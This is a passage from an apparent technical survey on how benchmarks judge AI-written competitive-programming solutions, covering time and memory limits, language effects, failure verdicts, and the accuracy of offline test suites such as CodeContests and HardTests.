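The simplest harness applies the same time limit to every program, regardless of the problem's own limit. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues used a five-second cutoff, mainly to catch endless loops. They didn't have access to Codeforces' largest tests, so they generated maximum-size inputs from the constraints in the problem statements.

All 22 of AlphaCode's C++ programs had counted as correct. By the researchers' count, eight of them ran for more than five seconds, although their table of average times shows nine. On five of those nine problems, AlphaCode's Python program finished in less than half a second, so a slow machine cannot explain the results. The C++ programs may have used methods that were too slow for these tests but fast enough for earlier, smaller ones. As Quan and colleagues note, DeepMind warned that programs that pass CodeContests' tests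 may still exceed the time limit. But three of the nine problems have Codeforces' lowest difficulty rating, 800, so some of the generated inputs may also have been faulty. Submitting the programs to Codeforces would have shown whether the programs or the inputs were at fault.

In this experiment, every program that finished did so within 1.5 seconds on average, so a cutoff of two seconds would probably have given the same results as five. This is consistent with the inversion example, where the two algorithms differ by a factor of more than 5,000 on 200,000 numbers. Almost any timeout will separate them if the test is large enough.

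A fixed timeout does more harm when the gap between acceptable and too-slow programs is narrow. Under Kattis' rule, a program that should fail may need only 1.5 times the limit. On the nine Latin American problems with a half-second limit, such a program could finish in 0.75 seconds and pass under a five-second timeout. It would be a slow positive, meaning a program that the harness accepts because its output is correct, even though it exceeds the official limit. The same timeout could also reject correct programs, because it is shorter than the official limit on the Latin American problem that allows 5.5 seconds and on five of the nine problems in the Codeforces set whose limits range from 1 to 25 seconds.

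Extra time may be partly justified when models answer in Python, which runs slower than C++. Quan and colleagues report that models mostly use Python on the offline benchmarks APPS and LiveCodeBench. But if the harness gives C++ programs the same extra time, it accepts slow algorithms that the contest was designed to exclude. Separate limits for each language, calibrated on known programs, would avoid this.

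### Does a model do better in C++ than in Python?

Two benchmarks from early 2025 seem to disagree about how much the programming language matters. For CodeElo, Quan and colleagues told several models which language to use and submitted their programs to Codeforces. Every model earned a higher rating in C++ than in Python, which the researchers attributed to time limits, since C++ programs run faster. When free to choose, nearly all models wrote Python more than 95% of the time, whereas 201 of 250 randomly chosen human submissions were in C++.

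A month later, in *ProBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested five models in C++, Java and Python on problems from Codeforces and two Chinese platforms, Luogu and Nowcoder. The share of problems solved varied by only about 2% between languages. They concluded that the models' reasoning was largely independent of language. *ProBench* also submits programs to the original platforms, so differences between local machines cannot explain the disagreement.

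Part of the explanation may be that the ProBench models solved almost only easy problems. The best of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved 40.7% of the easy problems, 2.6% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Python is usually fast enough when the intended solution takes few steps. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most models in CodeElo also struggled with all but the easiest problems, and several of the same models appear in both studies.

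The two studies also measured different things, so their findings may be compatible. If the 2% in ProBench means two percentage points, it is a large change for a weak model. Codestral, for example, solved only 5.1% of ProBench's problems in C++, so two points would be about two fifths of its score. A gap of that size can also accompany a large difference in rating. In CodeElo, Codestral solved 3.5% of the problems with one attempt and was rated 385, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 5.5% and was rated 513, although the ratings also reflect further attempts and the difficulty of the problems solved.

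The platforms could also have contributed. 344 of ProBench's 790 problems came from Luogu and Nowcoder, and any extra time a judge gives Python would narrow the gap.

Hadhoud and colleagues reported weaker results for Python in 2026, which supports the view that the programming language matters. Their strongest models solved many more hard problems than the models in ProBench, so time limits could have affected more of their results.

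None of this shows how much of the gap between C++ and Python comes from speed and how much from the model's skill in each language. An evaluator could find out by rerunning the Python programs that exceeded the time limit with a much longer limit. Programs that then passed would be correct but slow, and the rest would have failed for another reason. Until someone does this, a comparison between models should at least use the same language for all of them. Otherwise, a model that chooses C++ may look better at algorithms than an equally capable one that chooses Python.

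### Scoring speed beyond pass or fail

A time limit doesn't measure differences in speed between programs that pass. In the inversion problem, one program might take 4 milliseconds and another 1.9 seconds, and both would be accepted. Some researchers therefore give programs a graded score for speed.

*CodeArena* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) presents an online judge for model programs that compares each accepted program with the others for the same problem. A program's efficiency score is the share of accepted programs that took at least as long to run. If three accepted programs take 24, 42 and 48 milliseconds, they score 1, two thirds and one third. Mercury, an earlier benchmark, also combines correctness with a program's place in the distribution of running times, which requires many solutions to each problem.

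A ranking of this kind does not depend on a limit that someone chose, and it can still distinguish between models when all of them pass. But it ignores the size of the differences, so programs that took 24, 25 and 26 milliseconds would receive the same three scores as above. The score also depends on which other programs people have submitted, so an unchanged program's score can fall when people submit faster ones.

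CodeArena's leaderboard is hard to read as a measure of speed because it adds the efficiency score to a second score that rewards solving problems few other models have solved. In July 2024, GPT-4o had solved 89.1% of the problems and had 247 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 74.2% and had 228. Claude had earned about 11% more points per solved problem, but readers can't tell from the totals whether its programs were faster or it had solved problems that fewer other models had solved.

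A benchmark can instead compare a program's running time with that of a human program. Lertbanjongngam and colleagues chose, for each problem, the human program whose text most resembled AlphaCode's. The human program was significantly faster on 11 of the 22 problems in C++ and on 6 in Python. This comparison preserves the size of the difference, and often one program took a fraction of a second while the other took more than five seconds. However, a program with similar text is likely to use a similar method, so matching its speed does not show that AlphaCode's program was close to the best possible. With 100 runs each, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. On one problem, AlphaCode's C++ program took 2.4 milliseconds and the human one took 4.9, a difference too small to matter in a contest.

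Graded scores also need more accurate timing than a limit does, because a small error can change the order of any two programs with similar times, while it affects a pass/fail result only when a program runs close to the limit. Large inputs help here too, because the algorithm then takes up more of the running time than start-up and random variation do. CodeArena uses GPT-4o to write a test generator for each problem. In Du and colleagues' example, the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and the generator picks a random list length between 2 and 10,000. Even the longest list has only 50 million pairs, which compiled code can check in about 0.05 seconds. On a typical shorter list, a C++ program that checks every pair may be hard to tell from one that uses a much better method.

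## Memory limits, and how often model programs break either limit

A program that finishes within the time limit can still fail because it uses too much memory. Contest problems often allow only 256 MB, far less than an evaluator's machine has. An offline harness that does not enforce the memory limit will therefore accept some programs that the contest would reject.

### A program that is fast enough but too large

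The longest common subsequence of two strings is the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For "ABCB" and "BDCB" it is "BCB". The standard program fills a table in which each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i characters of one string and the first j of the other. If character i of the first string matches character j of the second, the value is one more than the value diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the values above and to the left.

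Suppose a problem gives two strings of 20,000 characters each, with limits of 2 seconds and 256 MB. A table with a cell for every pairing of a character from one string with a character from the other has 400 million cells, which compiled code can fill in roughly 0.4 seconds. But at 4 bytes a cell, the table takes up 1.6 GB, about six times the memory limit. The largest square table of such cells that fits in 256 MB is 8,192 by 8,192.

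Each cell depends only on its own row and the row above, so a program that needs just the length can keep only two rows, which take 160 KB. If the problem requires the subsequence itself, the program must trace a path back through the table, and two rows are not enough for that. It can either use 2 bits per cell to record which neighbour the value came from, or use Hirschberg's method, which works from both ends to find where the path crosses the middle row and then solves the two halves separately.

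| Method | Steps | Memory | Finds the subsequence itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, 4 bytes a cell | 400 million | 1.6 GB | Yes |
| Two rows, 4 bytes a cell | 400 million | 160 KB | No, only its length |
| Two rows plus 2 bits for every cell | 400 million | 100 MB | Yes |
| Hirschberg's method | 800 million | Under 1 MB | Yes |

As with time, the input bound has to leave a clear gap between the memory that efficient and wasteful solutions need. If the strings had only 10,000 characters, a full table would take 400 MB at 4 bytes a cell but 200 MB at 2 bytes. A contestant could then pass by choosing a smaller number type, without noticing that most of the table is unnecessary.

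### What a judge counts as memory

When a program requests an array, the operating system reserves a range of addresses for it but assigns physical memory only when the program first uses each part of the array, usually in blocks of 4 KB. A judge can limit either the reserved address space or the peak resident memory, which is the most physical memory the program occupies at any moment.

Suppose a C++ program declares the full 20,000 by 20,000 table in advance, and a test has strings of only 100 characters. The program reserves 1.6 GB but uses less than 1 MB. It fails this test under a limit on address space and passes under a limit on resident memory. The difference wouldn't matter at the ICPC, because the program would fail the largest tests anyway, but at the IOI it could determine whether the contestant gets any points for the easier subtasks.

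The verdict also depends on how the judge enforces the memory limit. On Linux, a judge can cap a program's address space, and the system then refuses any request that goes over the cap. Most programs crash when this happens, so the judge may record a runtime error. The judge can instead run the program in a control group, where the system tracks physical memory use and kills the program if it exceeds the limit. The judge can then look up why the program was killed and report "memory limit exceeded".

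Java programs are especially sensitive to this choice because they run inside the Java virtual machine. By default, the virtual machine reserves addresses for a heap (the area that holds the program's objects) of up to a quarter of the computer's memory, and it can reserve over a gigabyte more for its own data. Under a 256 MB cap on address space, the virtual machine may fail to start, whatever the program does. A limit on resident memory avoids this problem, but the virtual machine may delay clearing discarded objects while it has room, so a program that needs 20 MB at any one time can occupy 300 MB. A judge can prevent this by setting a maximum heap size, but a program that exceeds the maximum then stops with an exception, which the judge may count as a runtime error.

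Python reserves little more memory than it uses, so the two measures usually agree for a plain Python program. The main difficulty is the size of its data. A list stores an 8-byte reference for each entry, and each integer takes another 28 bytes unless several entries share it. If no entries share an integer, 256 MB holds a table of only about 2,700 by 2,700. An algorithm that fits easily within the memory limit in C++ can therefore exceed it in Python.

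### Failures recorded under another verdict

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 322 interactive problems, in which the program must ask a judge program for information. In one example, a C++ program by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B split a list in two and called itself on each part. It did not check for an empty part, so it kept calling itself until it crashed. Its memory use peaked at 265,472 KB, just over the limit of 256 MB (262,144 KB).

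The judge program reported a wrong answer because the submission ended without giving any answer. The exit code indicated a segmentation fault, which many judges would record as a runtime error. The researchers' harness compares peak resident memory with the problem's limit, so it counted this as a memory failure. Even that label is slightly misleading, because the bug was a missing check and no amount of memory would have been enough.

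The cause of a crash can also be hard to establish. Nogueira and colleagues describe a C++ program that created a list with one true-or-false entry for every pair of N items, or about 5 billion entries when N is 100,000. The program crashed, which they attributed to a failed memory allocation. *PROBE* has no memory verdict, so it recorded a runtime error.

This diagnosis may be wrong, because the program stores N as an ordinary integer, normally 32 bits long. N(N − 1) is too large for that type and would typically wrap round to a smaller number, giving a list of about 705 million entries. C++ packs eight such entries into a byte, so the list would take only 88 MB. The program could then have crashed by using an entry beyond the end of the list.

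Out-of-memory failures are easier to identify in Java, because the exception shows the cause. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of errors in generated code, found that they made up 0% to 3.4% of runtime errors in Java, depending on the model. If other languages are similar, counting these crashes as memory failures instead of runtime errors would not make memory failures common. But oversized arrays easily cause runtime errors in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand, according to the same study.

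### How rejected programs divide by verdict

Studies also differ in how they label a program with several faults. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on the second of ten tests, runs out of time on the ninth and passes the rest. Hadhoud and colleagues report the first failure, so they would record a wrong answer. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, rank time failures as worse than wrong answers, so they would record "time limit exceeded". *PROBE* counts each test run separately and would record 10% wrong answers, 10% timeouts and 80% passes.

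Wrong answers are the most common failure for every model in *InteractBench*. The table covers six of the models, all writing C++. The middle columns show shares of each model's failed programs. They do not add up to 100% because some programs instead failed to compile, broke the rules of the interaction or made too many queries. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Accepted | Wrong answer | Time | Memory | Runtime error | Time failures among all programs |
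|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.4% | 62.4% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.2% | 61.2% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 42.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 50.5% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 57.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.8% | 68.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.3% |

Memory failures were rare for all 16 configurations. Each generated ten programs per problem, and the published shares imply roughly 100 memory failures among 51,520 programs. However, interactive problems are a poor test of memory use, because the limit on queries often keeps the data small. In the problem that led to endless calls, for instance, the hidden expression had at most 200 symbols.

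*PROBE* found more timeouts on 1,651 ordinary problems from AtCoder and Aizu, another Japanese judge. *PROBE*'s time limits are three times the running time of the slowest reference solution in the same language. The table shows the average share of test runs that passed or timed out. The difficulty columns combine all five languages.

| Model | Passed, Python | Timeouts, Python | Timeouts, C++ | Timeouts, easiest problems | Timeouts, hardest problems |
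|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 20% | 15% | 7% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44% | 11% | 7% | 4% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41% | 14% | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 12% |

Every model timed out more often in Python than in any other language, even though Python had its own limits. Runtime errors also depended on the language, occurring in 17% of Qwen2.5 14B's test runs in Python and 3% in C++. One reason is that a Python program with a missing import or an undefined variable starts normally and then crashes, whereas a C++ compiler rejects such mistakes. In C++, 26% of the same model's results were compile errors.

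Timeouts became more common on harder problems, but so did other failures, so the mix of failures changed much less than the total. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, timeouts made up about 30% of failed test runs on the easiest problems and 33% on the hardest. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share rose from about 6% to 10%. *PROBE* measures difficulty by how complex the code in human solutions is, so a short program based on a difficult idea may count as easy.

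Jha and Jha gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 315 Codeforces problems and asked for a plan and a proof, followed by a Python program. Only one program from either model exceeded the five-second time limit. Most rejections were for wrong answers, which made up 183 of GPT-4o's 199 rejections and 80 of Claude's 115. Claude also had 31 compile errors, partly because long explanations disrupted the format of its answers.

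Jha and Jha conclude that the models' main weakness is correctness, not efficiency, but their tests cannot show that efficiency is the lesser problem. They used at most three public tests per problem, and they acknowledge that such light tests partly explain the lack of timeouts. They also had no verdict for programs that exceed the memory limit.

Other studies add little on memory. Yang and colleagues collected verdicts and memory use from live judges for *ProBench*, but they grouped memory failures with wrong answers and timeouts as "reasoning errors". None of these studies gives a separate figure for how often models exceed the memory limit on ordinary contest problems with full-size tests.

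### Whether stronger models break the limits less often

Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LiveOIBench*, compared the verdicts on six models' solutions to olympiad problems, using the organisers' own tests. Models with stronger reasoning had substantially fewer time-limit, memory-limit and compile failures, but runtime errors fell less. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that strong models write more heavily optimised code, with custom data structures and direct handling of memory addresses, and that such code crashes more easily.

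In *InteractBench*, time failures made up a larger share of rejections for Gemini 3 Pro than for any other model. This seems to contradict *LiveOIBench*, mainly because the two studies calculate their percentages differently. *LiveOIBench* divides by all submissions, so when a model solves more problems, a smaller percentage is left for failures of every kind. *InteractBench* divides by failed programs only. For example, if a weak model has 9 time failures among 90 rejections and a strong one has 6 among 40, the strong model breaks the limit less often, but time failures make up 15% of its rejections, compared with 10% for the weak model.

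Strong models may also fail for different reasons than weak ones. A program must compile before it can exceed the time limit, and in an interactive problem it must also communicate correctly to get far. Weak models often fail before that point. For instance, 40.1% of GPT-OSS-120B's failures were programs that waited for input that never came. Strong models' failures are more likely to be on problems where a correct but slow method is easy to find and a fast one is not.

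Even as a share of all programs, timeouts in *InteractBench* do not fall steadily as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded the time limit with 3.5% of its programs and Qwen3-14B with 2.3%, although Gemini solved almost ten times as many problems. In *PROBE*, GPT-4.1 mini had both the highest pass rate and the fewest timeouts, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had the second-highest pass rate and the most timeouts. How a model tends to write programs appears to matter as well as its overall ability. *LiveOIBench* is the only one of these studies to report a clear improvement in memory failures, and *InteractBench* has too few of them to confirm it.

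Telling a model about a failure helps somewhat. Nogueira and colleagues gave models two chances to revise a rejected program. If the program had timed out, they told the model only that it took too long. Timeouts fell by an average of two percentage points and compile errors by four. In a similar experiment with five rounds, Li, Shen and colleagues reduced GPT-5.2's time failures from about nine problems to five, but its runtime errors rose from about two to 14.

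### Benchmarks that score memory use

A memory limit does not distinguish between the programs that need 160 KB and 100 MB for the subsequence problem. EffiBench, a 2024 benchmark built from LeetCode problems, compares the time and memory use of generated programs with those of efficient human solutions. It scores both peak memory and total memory use, which is the amount in use multiplied by how long the program holds it. The second measure partly rewards speed, so a program that holds 200 MB for a tenth of a second does better than one that holds 50 MB for a second, even though its peak is four times as high.

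*Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) measures average memory use with a profiler that samples the size of a program's heap and stack every millisecond. These sizes can include memory that the program has reserved but not used, and the average can hide a short peak. A program that needs 400 MB for a tenth of its run and 10 MB for the rest averages 49 MB but would fail under a contest limit of 256 MB.

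Like speed scores, memory scores need large inputs. With two strings of 100 characters, the full subsequence table takes about 40 KB, and keeping only two rows takes less than 1 KB. Both are tiny compared with the several megabytes Python uses before the program reads any input.

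## Wrong verdicts from offline test suites

Poor tests can produce wrong verdicts even when an evaluator enforces the right limits on a well-calibrated machine. Most offline datasets contain substitutes for the contest's original tests. These substitutes accept some programs that the contest would reject and reject some that it would accept.

### Why the official tests are missing

Contest sites publish their problem statements and many accepted programs, but most keep their test files private. He, Choi and colleagues (*HARDTESTGEN*, 2025) gathered problems from 13 sites and found that the setters' tests for most of them were unavailable to outsiders. Codeforces displays short tests in full after a contest but truncates the long ones that expose slow programs.

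The early datasets filled this gap in different ways. APPS, from 2021, has 10,000 problems and uses tests collected from websites, about 21 per problem. CodeContests has 13,610 problems and combines the tests DeepMind could collect with altered copies of them. TACO, from 2023, has 26,433 problems, and a language model generated its test inputs.

Researchers still have trouble getting official tests. *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of model ratings based on Codeforces problems, used difficult inputs written by a language model because the official tests were unavailable.

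### What the substitutes miss

Like EvalPlus, CodeContests makes new inputs by altering old ones, a method called mutation. A script changes numbers, flips bits in binary data, or swaps and changes characters in strings. Li and colleagues ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it if all 30 gave the same output. For each problem, they stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time.

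Slightly mutating a short input produces another short input, so mutation does little to expose slow programs. It can also break the problem's constraints. Suppose a number must be positive and a mutation changes it from 1 to 0. The 30 correct programs may all print the same output, while another correct program divides by that number and crashes. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran validator programs on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% obeyed the constraints.

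A language model that writes inputs directly, as for TACO, can read the constraints but may not follow them. It also cannot write out a very large input, such as a graph with a million vertices. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) compared tests written by 15 models. Depending on the model, the tests exposed 33% to 52% of wrong-answer faults but only 16% to 28% of time-limit faults.

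Size is no longer an obstacle if the model writes a generator, a short program that prints the input. A validator, usually also written by a model, then checks the inputs. But a large random input is often an easy one. He et al. give the example of a problem where a program must compute the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately. In a randomly grown tree with 100,000 nodes, a typical node is about a dozen steps from the root, so the program needs roughly a million steps. It needs five billion if the tree is a single long chain, so the generator has to build that chain on purpose.

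Random inputs also tend to have the same answer. In "Backspace", two long random strings of similar length almost always give NO, so a program that prints NO every time would pass a suite made only of such pairs.

Validators can also contain mistakes. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a validator in Wang and colleagues' dataset that rejected a zero the problem allows, so no test covered that case. Another accepted an input with almost two million friendships in a social network, although the problem statement promises at most 100,000. A correct program written for the smaller number might exceed the time limit.

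### AlphaCode's audit

A false positive is a program that passes the tests but gives wrong output on some valid input. The best-known figures come from an audit by Li and colleagues for the 2022 AlphaCode paper. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and examined one passing program per problem by hand. They also looked for slow positives, which are correct programs that would exceed the contest's limits.

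| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | No time limit on most problems |
| CodeContests, collected tests only | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

For the final version, Li and colleagues added the mutated tests. They also dropped problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or where every test had the same output. Wrong programs fell from 31 in 50 to 2 in 50, but slow ones rose from 13 to 21. The slow count rose because the audit looked only at programs that passed, and the new tests had removed most of the wrong programs while letting the slow ones through.

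These percentages come from only 50 programs, so they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 60% for the 46% figure (23 programs) and about 1% to 13% for the 4% figure.

The false positive rates also depend on where the programs came from. The model was weak, and it had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, compared with 10,000 on APPS and 200 on HumanEval. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and one wrong program in a thousand. If one attempt in ten is correct, fewer than 1% of the passing programs are wrong, but if only one in 100,000 is correct, 99% are wrong. Li and colleagues noted that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the false positive rate.

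Measurements by He and colleagues show that the share of passing programs that are actually wrong depends heavily on the model. They obtained official verdicts for programs by three models, either from Codeforces' judge or from official tests that AtCoder had released, and then ran the same programs on mutated tests made in the style of CodeContests. Averaged over four levels of difficulty, 48% of the programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the mutated tests were officially rejected, compared with 38% for the larger 14B version and 15% for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, the share was 0.5% on the easiest problems and 42% on the hardest. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so AlphaCode's 46% is a poor guide to their results, except perhaps on problems that they rarely solve.

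An audit of programs that passed CodeContests' tests found that 42% were correct but too slow and 4% were wrong. The programs all came from one weak model. Later papers quote the combined figure of 46% without these qualifications. He et al., for example, write in their introduction that 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests' tests are correct but too slow.

### Correct programs that fail

The opposite error is a false negative, where the tests reject a correct program. The CodeContests dataset includes human-written programs labelled as correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the Python ones on the dataset's own tests. Of the 122 problems with at least one such program, 35 (29%) had at least one that the tests rejected.

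CodeContests can give wrong verdicts for two reasons. Some of its mutated test inputs break the problem's constraints. Other problems have several valid outputs, but the dataset has no checkers for them, so its tests accept only one. A model given thousands of attempts may eventually write a correct program that happens to print that output, so its score depends partly on luck. He et al. found that 25.4% of the problems in their own dataset need a checker, close to Li et al.'s estimate of a quarter.

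Some offline test suites reject almost every program, including correct ones. Wang and colleagues took submissions with known verdicts for 10,166 problems and ran them on CodeContests' tests. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs and at least 90% of the incorrect ones. A model will almost always fail such a problem, even if its program is correct.

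### Four repairs

Two rates describe the accuracy of a test suite. The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect programs that it rejects. Neither means much alone, since a suite that rejects everything has a true negative rate of 100%.

Wang and colleagues built CodeContests+ by removing unsuitable problems from CodeContests and replacing the tests for the remaining 11,690. For each problem, a language model writes a generator and about 20 commands that run it with different settings to produce small, large and unusual inputs. Another model writes a validator that checks the inputs, and its error messages go back to the first model until every input passes. The system also writes checkers.

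Wang and colleagues evaluated CodeContests+ with 1.72 million labelled submissions, up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones per problem. This took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. With about as many tests per problem as the original CodeContests, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many problems whose tests both accepted correct submissions and rejected incorrect ones at high rates. A version with a quarter as many tests still had over 80% more such problems than the original.

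**HardTests**, a dataset by He and colleagues, covers 26,600 problems. For each one, GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly and several generators for larger ones. If a problem's answer is a category, such as yes or no, GPT-4o writes a separate generator for each category. It also describes some faulty or slow programs and writes generators meant to make them fail. Up to eight human-written programs supply the expected outputs, and two of them must agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Using GPT-4o costs about $0.23 per problem.

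The inputs aimed at faulty programs made a large difference for weak models. On problems at the second level of difficulty, 53% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed the other tests were correct, and adding these inputs raised the figure to 95%. The benefit was much smaller for human programs. On average, 79% of those that passed HardTests were correct, compared with 78% for CodeContests and 81% for TACO, although TACO rejected many more correct programs. He et al. attribute the difference between model and human programs to slow programs. Time-limit failures made up 30.0% of the three models' incorrect programs and 14.9% of the incorrect human ones, though the human programs came from a different selection of problems.

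Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *CodeContests-O* by using feedback from real programs to revise the test generators from CodeContests+. They ran the generated tests on programs known to be correct or incorrect, then gave GPT-5 a report on the programs that got the wrong verdict. GPT-5 used the report to edit the generator and its commands. The cycle ended after three rounds, or earlier if the true positive rate reached 95% and the true negative rate 90%. The final suites have 40 tests on average.

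CodeHacker, a system by Shi and colleagues, attacks individual programs, as a contestant does in a Codeforces hack. It first finds and corrects mistakes in a problem's validator and checker, with help from human experts on fewer than 5% of problems. Then it takes an incorrect program that passed the existing tests, tries small inputs on it and writes an input designed to make it fail. Using DeepSeek V3.2, the system broke 65% of its targets, but only 24% with the model's reasoning mode turned off. Shi and colleagues added the successful inputs to CodeContests+ to create CodeContests++.

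The table compares the datasets, and all figures are percentages. Shi and colleagues tested C++ programs on 2,000 problems. In their columns, the number before the slash covers problems that can be judged by ordinary output comparison, and the number after it covers those that need a special checker. Cai and colleagues used a pool of about 11 million programs, and their CodeContests+ figures are for its largest version.

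| Dataset | True positive rate (Shi and colleagues) | True negative rate (Shi and colleagues) | True positive rate (Cai and colleagues) | True negative rate (Cai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 99.0 / 84.7 | 76.3 / 77.7 | 85.2 | 81.5 |
| TACO | 96.5 / 82.7 | 83.7 / 85.5 | – | – |
| HardTests | 98.3 / 86.6 | 79.3 / 75.4 | 68.1 | 89.2 |
| CodeContests+ | 96.0 / 96.6 | 85.7 / 84.0 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
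| CodeContests-O | – | – | 89.4 | 90.9 |
| CodeContests++ | 95.9 / 96.4 | 96.3 / 96.1 | – | – |

The figures for CodeContests-O and CodeContests++ are probably somewhat too high. Cai and colleagues measured their rates on the same programs that supplied the feedback. The feedback added little, though, since their tests already had rates of 86.0% and 89.4% before it. Shi and colleagues wrote their inputs to break particular incorrect programs, and their true negative rate appears to count those programs. A new model may make mistakes that neither set of tests catches. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that their system still has difficulty exposing time and memory failures.

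Errors in a test suite can hide each other. In one experiment, removing invalid inputs from CodeContests+ lowered its true negative rate from 82.18% to 82.08% on problems that need a checker, because some incorrect programs had failed only on those inputs.

Shi and colleagues regard a slightly lower true positive rate as an improvement, arguing that a stronger suite exposes bugs in programs that the contest accepted. This can happen because official tests have gaps too. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,046 programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Claude Opus 4.8, without tools, found a failing input for 67% of these programs. But a suite may also reject an accepted program because one of the suite's tests is invalid. The true positive rate alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has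 to check whether the failing input is valid.

### Why HardTests scores both 98% and 68%

The table gives HardTests a true positive rate of 98.3% in one study and 68.1% in the other. Part of the gap arises because the two figures cover different problems. The 98.3% figure excludes problems that need a special checker, and averaging Shi and colleagues' two groups gives 92.4%.

Shi and colleagues also removed invalid tests before measuring anything. These made up only 2.7% of HardTests, but a single invalid test can make a suite reject correct programs. If the invalid tests were distributed at random among suites of 40, two thirds of the suites would contain at least one. They also used their corrected checkers, tested only C++ programs and copied Codeforces' compiler settings. Cai and colleagues don't mention removing invalid tests from HardTests. Their programs came from CodeContests, which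 includes Python and Java as well as C++, so some correct programs may have failed because they were written in a slower language.

The results for CodeContests+ help to separate these causes. Shi and colleagues counted 99.7% of its tests as valid, so removing the rest should hardly matter. Yet its true positive rate is about 96% in their study and 84% to 86% in Cai and colleagues', depending on the version. This suggests that roughly 11 points of the difference come from the programs, checkers and judging set-up and would affect any dataset. The rate for HardTests falls by about 24 points. The other 13 points most likely come from its invalid tests and its checkers, although the two studies also used different selections of problems.

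Cai and colleagues suggest instead that HardTests focuses so heavily on edge cases that it filters out valid programs. This is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' 98.3%, because a correct program should pass a valid edge case. The averages that He and colleagues themselves report, between 92% and 96% depending on who wrote the programs, are also closer to Shi and colleagues' result. Still, the lower figure may be more realistic for an evaluator who runs HardTests without cleaning it first.

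Measurements of CodeContests disagree as well. Wang and colleagues found that the tests for more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems rejected at least 90% of correct programs, so the average true positive rate per problem cannot be higher than about 65%. Cai and colleagues report 85.2%. They had discarded correct programs that failed the public tests, which would raise the rate, and they may have averaged over programs instead of problems. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers ran the tests.

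### How the errors change a score

Let p be the share of a model's programs that are really correct. The share that a test suite accepts is then:

p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × (1 − true negative rate)

Suppose 30% of the programs are correct, and the suite has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.8. Out of 100 programs, the suite accepts 27 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 incorrect ones. The reported score is 41%, and about a third of the accepted programs are incorrect.

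The table shows the reported score for other models, and for a better suite on which both rates are 0.96.

| Really correct | Reported with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 | Reported with both rates at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |
| 30% | 41% | 32% |
| 60% | 62% | 59% |
| 90% | 83% | 87% |

The weaker suite overstates a model's score when fewer than two thirds of its programs are correct and understates it when more than two thirds are. It also shrinks the gap between any two models to 70% of its real size, so a ten-point improvement appears as seven points.

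An evaluator who knows both rates can reverse the calculation. Subtracting 20%, the share of incorrect programs that pass, from the reported 41% and dividing by 0.7 gives the original 30%. But the correction is only as accurate as the rates, which researchers usually measure on other programs. If a model's failures are mostly slow programs and the suite has few large tests, the suite's true negative rate for that model will be lower than the published one.

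False positives matter even more when a model has many attempts. If each incorrect program has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass, in which case pass@10 counts the problem as solved. The real figure is usually lower because a model's attempts at one problem often share the same mistake, but this is still one reason to distrust high pass@k scores on weak tests.

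### Whether better tests change the ranking of models

If a test suite wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected programs at the same rates for every model, its errors would distort the scores but not change the ranking. The ranking can change when the suite catches a larger share of one model's mistakes than another's.

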